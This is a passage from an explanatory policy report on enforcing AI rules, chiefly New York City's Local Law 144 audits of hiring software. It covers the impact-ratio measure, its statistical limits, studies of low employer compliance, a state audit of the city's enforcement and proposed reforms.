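The lack of fines after four months means little. The Commission had a larger team to enforce the Digital Services Act, with experience from competition cases. Christoph notes that it opened its first case, against the social network X, within months of the rules taking effect, but still fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

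In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the letter calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the strictest duties rest largely on the companies' own declarations. The threat of fines depends on this capacity, since a company has little reason to fear a fine if officials cannot prove that its declaration was false.

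The main shortage therefore differs from place to place. Britain's institute most needs legal powers, and Denmark needed a law naming its authorities before it could give them staff. The EU's safety unit has strong powers on paper, so more reviewers would probably help it most. Most high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If recruiting and training an inspector takes a year, national authorities need to start hiring by the end of 2026, before most of the technical standards those inspectors will use are finished.

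## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried to enforce an AI law without first hiring specialists. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The law turns the broad goal of fair hiring into a number that employers must publish. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

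### What the city requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to assess applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications it assesses.

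The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and assigned enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly deals with deceptive sales practices. The details are in the DCWP's rules and its official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The table compares these details with the six parts of a regulatory test.

| Part | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
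| Thing under test | A tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion |
| Property | Differences in results between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups |
| Measurement | The impact ratio |
| Pass mark | None |
| Evidence | A summary of the latest yearly audit, on the employer's website |
| Consequence of failing | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit or notice; none for a poor result |

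New York City's required audit tests for something narrower than fair hiring, because it does not have to cover age or disability. It could have missed the problem that led to the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, reached in 2023 with a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants.

### The impact ratio

The auditor starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women (the figures are invented). The men's rate is 30 per cent and the women's is 21 per cent, so

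impact ratio for women = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

The auditor does the same for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of sex and race, so a full audit can contain 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

The formula comes from a 1978 federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Under the guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below 0.80, and the tool would have had to select 240 women to reach that threshold. But the guideline is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a low ratio can still defend its method by showing that it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) wants regulators to ask whether AI tools meet that standard too. Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the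 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination.

New York's law uses the ratio but not the threshold. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the tool complies as fully as one that publishes 0.95. The guidance includes a reminder that other laws prohibit discrimination, so any consequence of a low ratio has to come from another agency or a private lawsuit.

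One of those agencies has since become less likely to act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that exclude one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The impact ratio measures this kind of discrimination. Applicants can still sue, and the city has its own Commission on Human Rights.

Even with a threshold, the ratio would be only a rough guide. If the tool had assessed only 100 men and 100 women and selected 30 men and 21 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. When most people pass, the ratio can also be high despite a large difference in rejection rates. If 96 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.83, above four-fifths, although the tool rejects women at five times the rate of men.

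Many tools score candidates and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed that this can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits and has to use the median measure itself.

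### Why one ratio does not settle fairness

A low impact ratio doesn't on its own show that a tool is unfair, because the groups may contain different shares of suitable applicants. There are several reasonable ways to correct for this, but they conflict with one another.

The conflict became widely known through software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a formula that explains how both could be right:

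FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a hiring tool, the terms mean the following:

- p is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable for the job.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects.

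The formula follows from counting applicants. Out of N applicants, the tool selects N × p × (1 − FNR) suitable ones. For each suitable applicant it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. The false positive rate is the number of unsuitable applicants selected divided by the number of unsuitable applicants, N × (1 − p).

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. Half of group A is suitable, but only a fifth of group B is.

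| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An employer could call this tool fair because selected candidates are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from, and suitable candidates are equally likely to be selected. An unsuitable applicant from group B could object that the tool selects one in five of group A's unsuitable applicants but only one in twenty of group B's. Better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict. If the groups have different shares of suitable applicants, and a tool selects some suitable and some unsuitable applicants from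 each, at least one of these three rates must differ between the groups.

The city's auditor would see only the last row. The impact ratio for group B is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40, half the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.80. To reach that threshold without changing group A's results, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B. At most 200 of them could be suitable, so precision for that group would be no higher than 0.5.

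The other measures are not a safe alternative because they depend on someone's judgment of who is suitable. Employers usually find out only whether the people they hired were suitable, and their records of who did well may reflect past managers' prejudices. If managers underrated staff from group B for years, the figure of one-fifth is a product of that discrimination. The impact ratio requires only a count of who applied and who got through. That makes it a sensible first check, but the city's law does not then require employers to explain a low ratio.

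### Employers decide whether the law applies

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
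| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students also could not see notices that employers emailed to people after they applied. The researchers wrote to the employers to check for missed documents and found two more audits.

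Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 253 employers with jobs in the city were breaking the law. Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One needs an audit because it gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and a written test and an interview 30 per cent each. The other can say that it does not need one because it gives the score 30 per cent and the test and interview 35 per cent each.

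An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

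Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying shaped both the law's narrow definition and the choice to leave out characteristics such as age and disability. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law.

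### What the published audits contain

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A ratio below 0.8 on a company's own website is evidence for a lawsuit, while the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year if the law counts one violation a day. Wright and colleagues point out that a company's lawyers may consider not publishing the smaller risk. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

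The published results are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and reported that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study counted ratios and this one counted audits, so both results can be true. If each ratio had a nine in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 per cent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one such ratio. The reported share therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher counts ratios or audits, and an official who set a pass mark would have to choose between them.

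Missing data make the published ratios uncertain. Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and DCWP does not let auditors guess. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. In the example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose a further 500 applicants had not given their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 210 ÷ 1,500 = 14 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 710 ÷ 1,500 = 47 per cent. With the men's rate at 30 per cent, the impact ratio could range from 0.47 to 1.58.

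Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that gave enough information and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The method deliberately assumes the worst case. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share fell to 28 per cent.

Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This affected Native American and Pacific Islander applicants most. The exemption exists because a ratio based on a dozen people means little, but it leaves these applicants with no information about how the tool treats them.

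Auditors may also use data that have little to do with the employer. Several companies can pool their records, and a company using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other companies' applicants. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. At least one auditor gave invented applicants random scores. With enough applicants, random scores produce ratios close to 1 for every group, regardless of how the real tool scores people.

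*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that New York City left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters ignore a biased score, or add a bias of their own, an audit of the software alone will give the wrong picture of who gets the job.

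### A law that waits for complaints

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. By mid-2025 it had received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

One reason may be that applicants lack the information to complain with confidence. Under the agency's guidance, a complaint should include the tool's name and type, but someone whose employer failed to give notice, itself a violation, has no obvious way to learn either. Even applicants who look for the information struggle. Of the documents that Cornell's trained students thought might be audits, only 31 per cent were. None of the real audits explained the results well enough to help a job seeker decide what to do, and employers do not have to offer human review instead of using the tool.

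In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint route by calling 311, the city's general helpline. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

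Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's office concluded that DCWP may look for violations on its own initiative but rarely does. The agency blamed limited resources and said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see such evidence, given the state of the helpline and a definition that keeps violations hidden.

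### One problem or seventeen

The Comptroller's staff also tested how well DCWP could judge audits. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

These figures come from DLA Piper and from Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and would gain business from stricter enforcement. The 17 are only potential violations, and a full investigation might clear some of the companies. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

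DCWP's commissioner had already told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", and that it had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But lack of money does not explain everything, because DCWP also skipped two steps that would have cost far less than a team of engineers. The Comptroller found that it did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had helped write the rules, when it decided whether companies had broken them. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook, a formal procedure for such reviews.

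The choice of companies had another flaw. DCWP took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, so it missed companies that had posted nothing.

### What the city has changed

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

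Those refusals date from the previous administration. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and it advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

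The agency may not use its new capacity to check hiring software under Local Law 144. Its recent initiatives on personalised prices, hidden fees, subscriptions and customer service also need investigators. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline reported in May that a separate bill would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement.

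### Which repair should come first

The law's four main weaknesses need different fixes. Better staff can find the 17 problems in 32 published audits, and a working helpline can bring in more complaints. Neither affects an employer that says its score counts for only 30 per cent of the decision. DCWP could ask for proof, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas, but if the claim is true, the law doesn't require an audit, however biased the score is.

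A pass mark alone could make matters worse. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 now risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. If the city banned tools below 0.80, that employer would have a stronger reason to adjust its weights so that the law no longer applied, or to switch to test data that produced a higher ratio.

The definition should therefore come first. Wright and colleagues would extend it to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. More employers would have to pay for audits, including some whose recruiters barely look at the score, but they could avoid the cost by switching the score off. The narrow three-part test is in DCWP's rules, so the agency could probably widen it without waiting for the Council, as long as it stayed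 within the law's wording.

The city could then set a threshold, but only to trigger questions. An employer whose ratio fell below 0.80 would have to show that its tool measures what the job requires and that no equally effective method would exclude fewer people. This would allow for cases like group B, where a low ratio may have an innocent explanation. The rule would need a minimum sample size, or chance alone would trigger many of the investigations.

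Gerchick and colleagues suggest an easier improvement that needs no agreement about fairness. Employers would send every audit to the city in a standard format, and the city would keep them all on one public page. Some employers and auditors now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and copying documents that they could have gotten from a public register in minutes.

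### The first public data of its kind

Supporters of the law can point out that no government had required companies to publish such figures before 2023. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the 116 audits into an open dataset. Because the audits were published, researchers could discover the random test scores and the missing applicants, and the Comptroller could compare the audits with DCWP's own reviews. If companies had filed them secretly with the agency, its finding of one problem among 32 companies would probably have gone unchallenged.

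Wright and colleagues, among the law's sharpest critics, also credit it with making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. The company that stopped using such software for New York jobs is an example, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

This benefit supports the case for requiring disclosure before anyone sets a limit. But that order works only if the disclosures are representative, and in New York the employers with the worst results have had both a reason and a way to keep them out of the data. A city that used the 116 audits to choose a pass mark would be basing it largely on companies that were willing to disclose their results.
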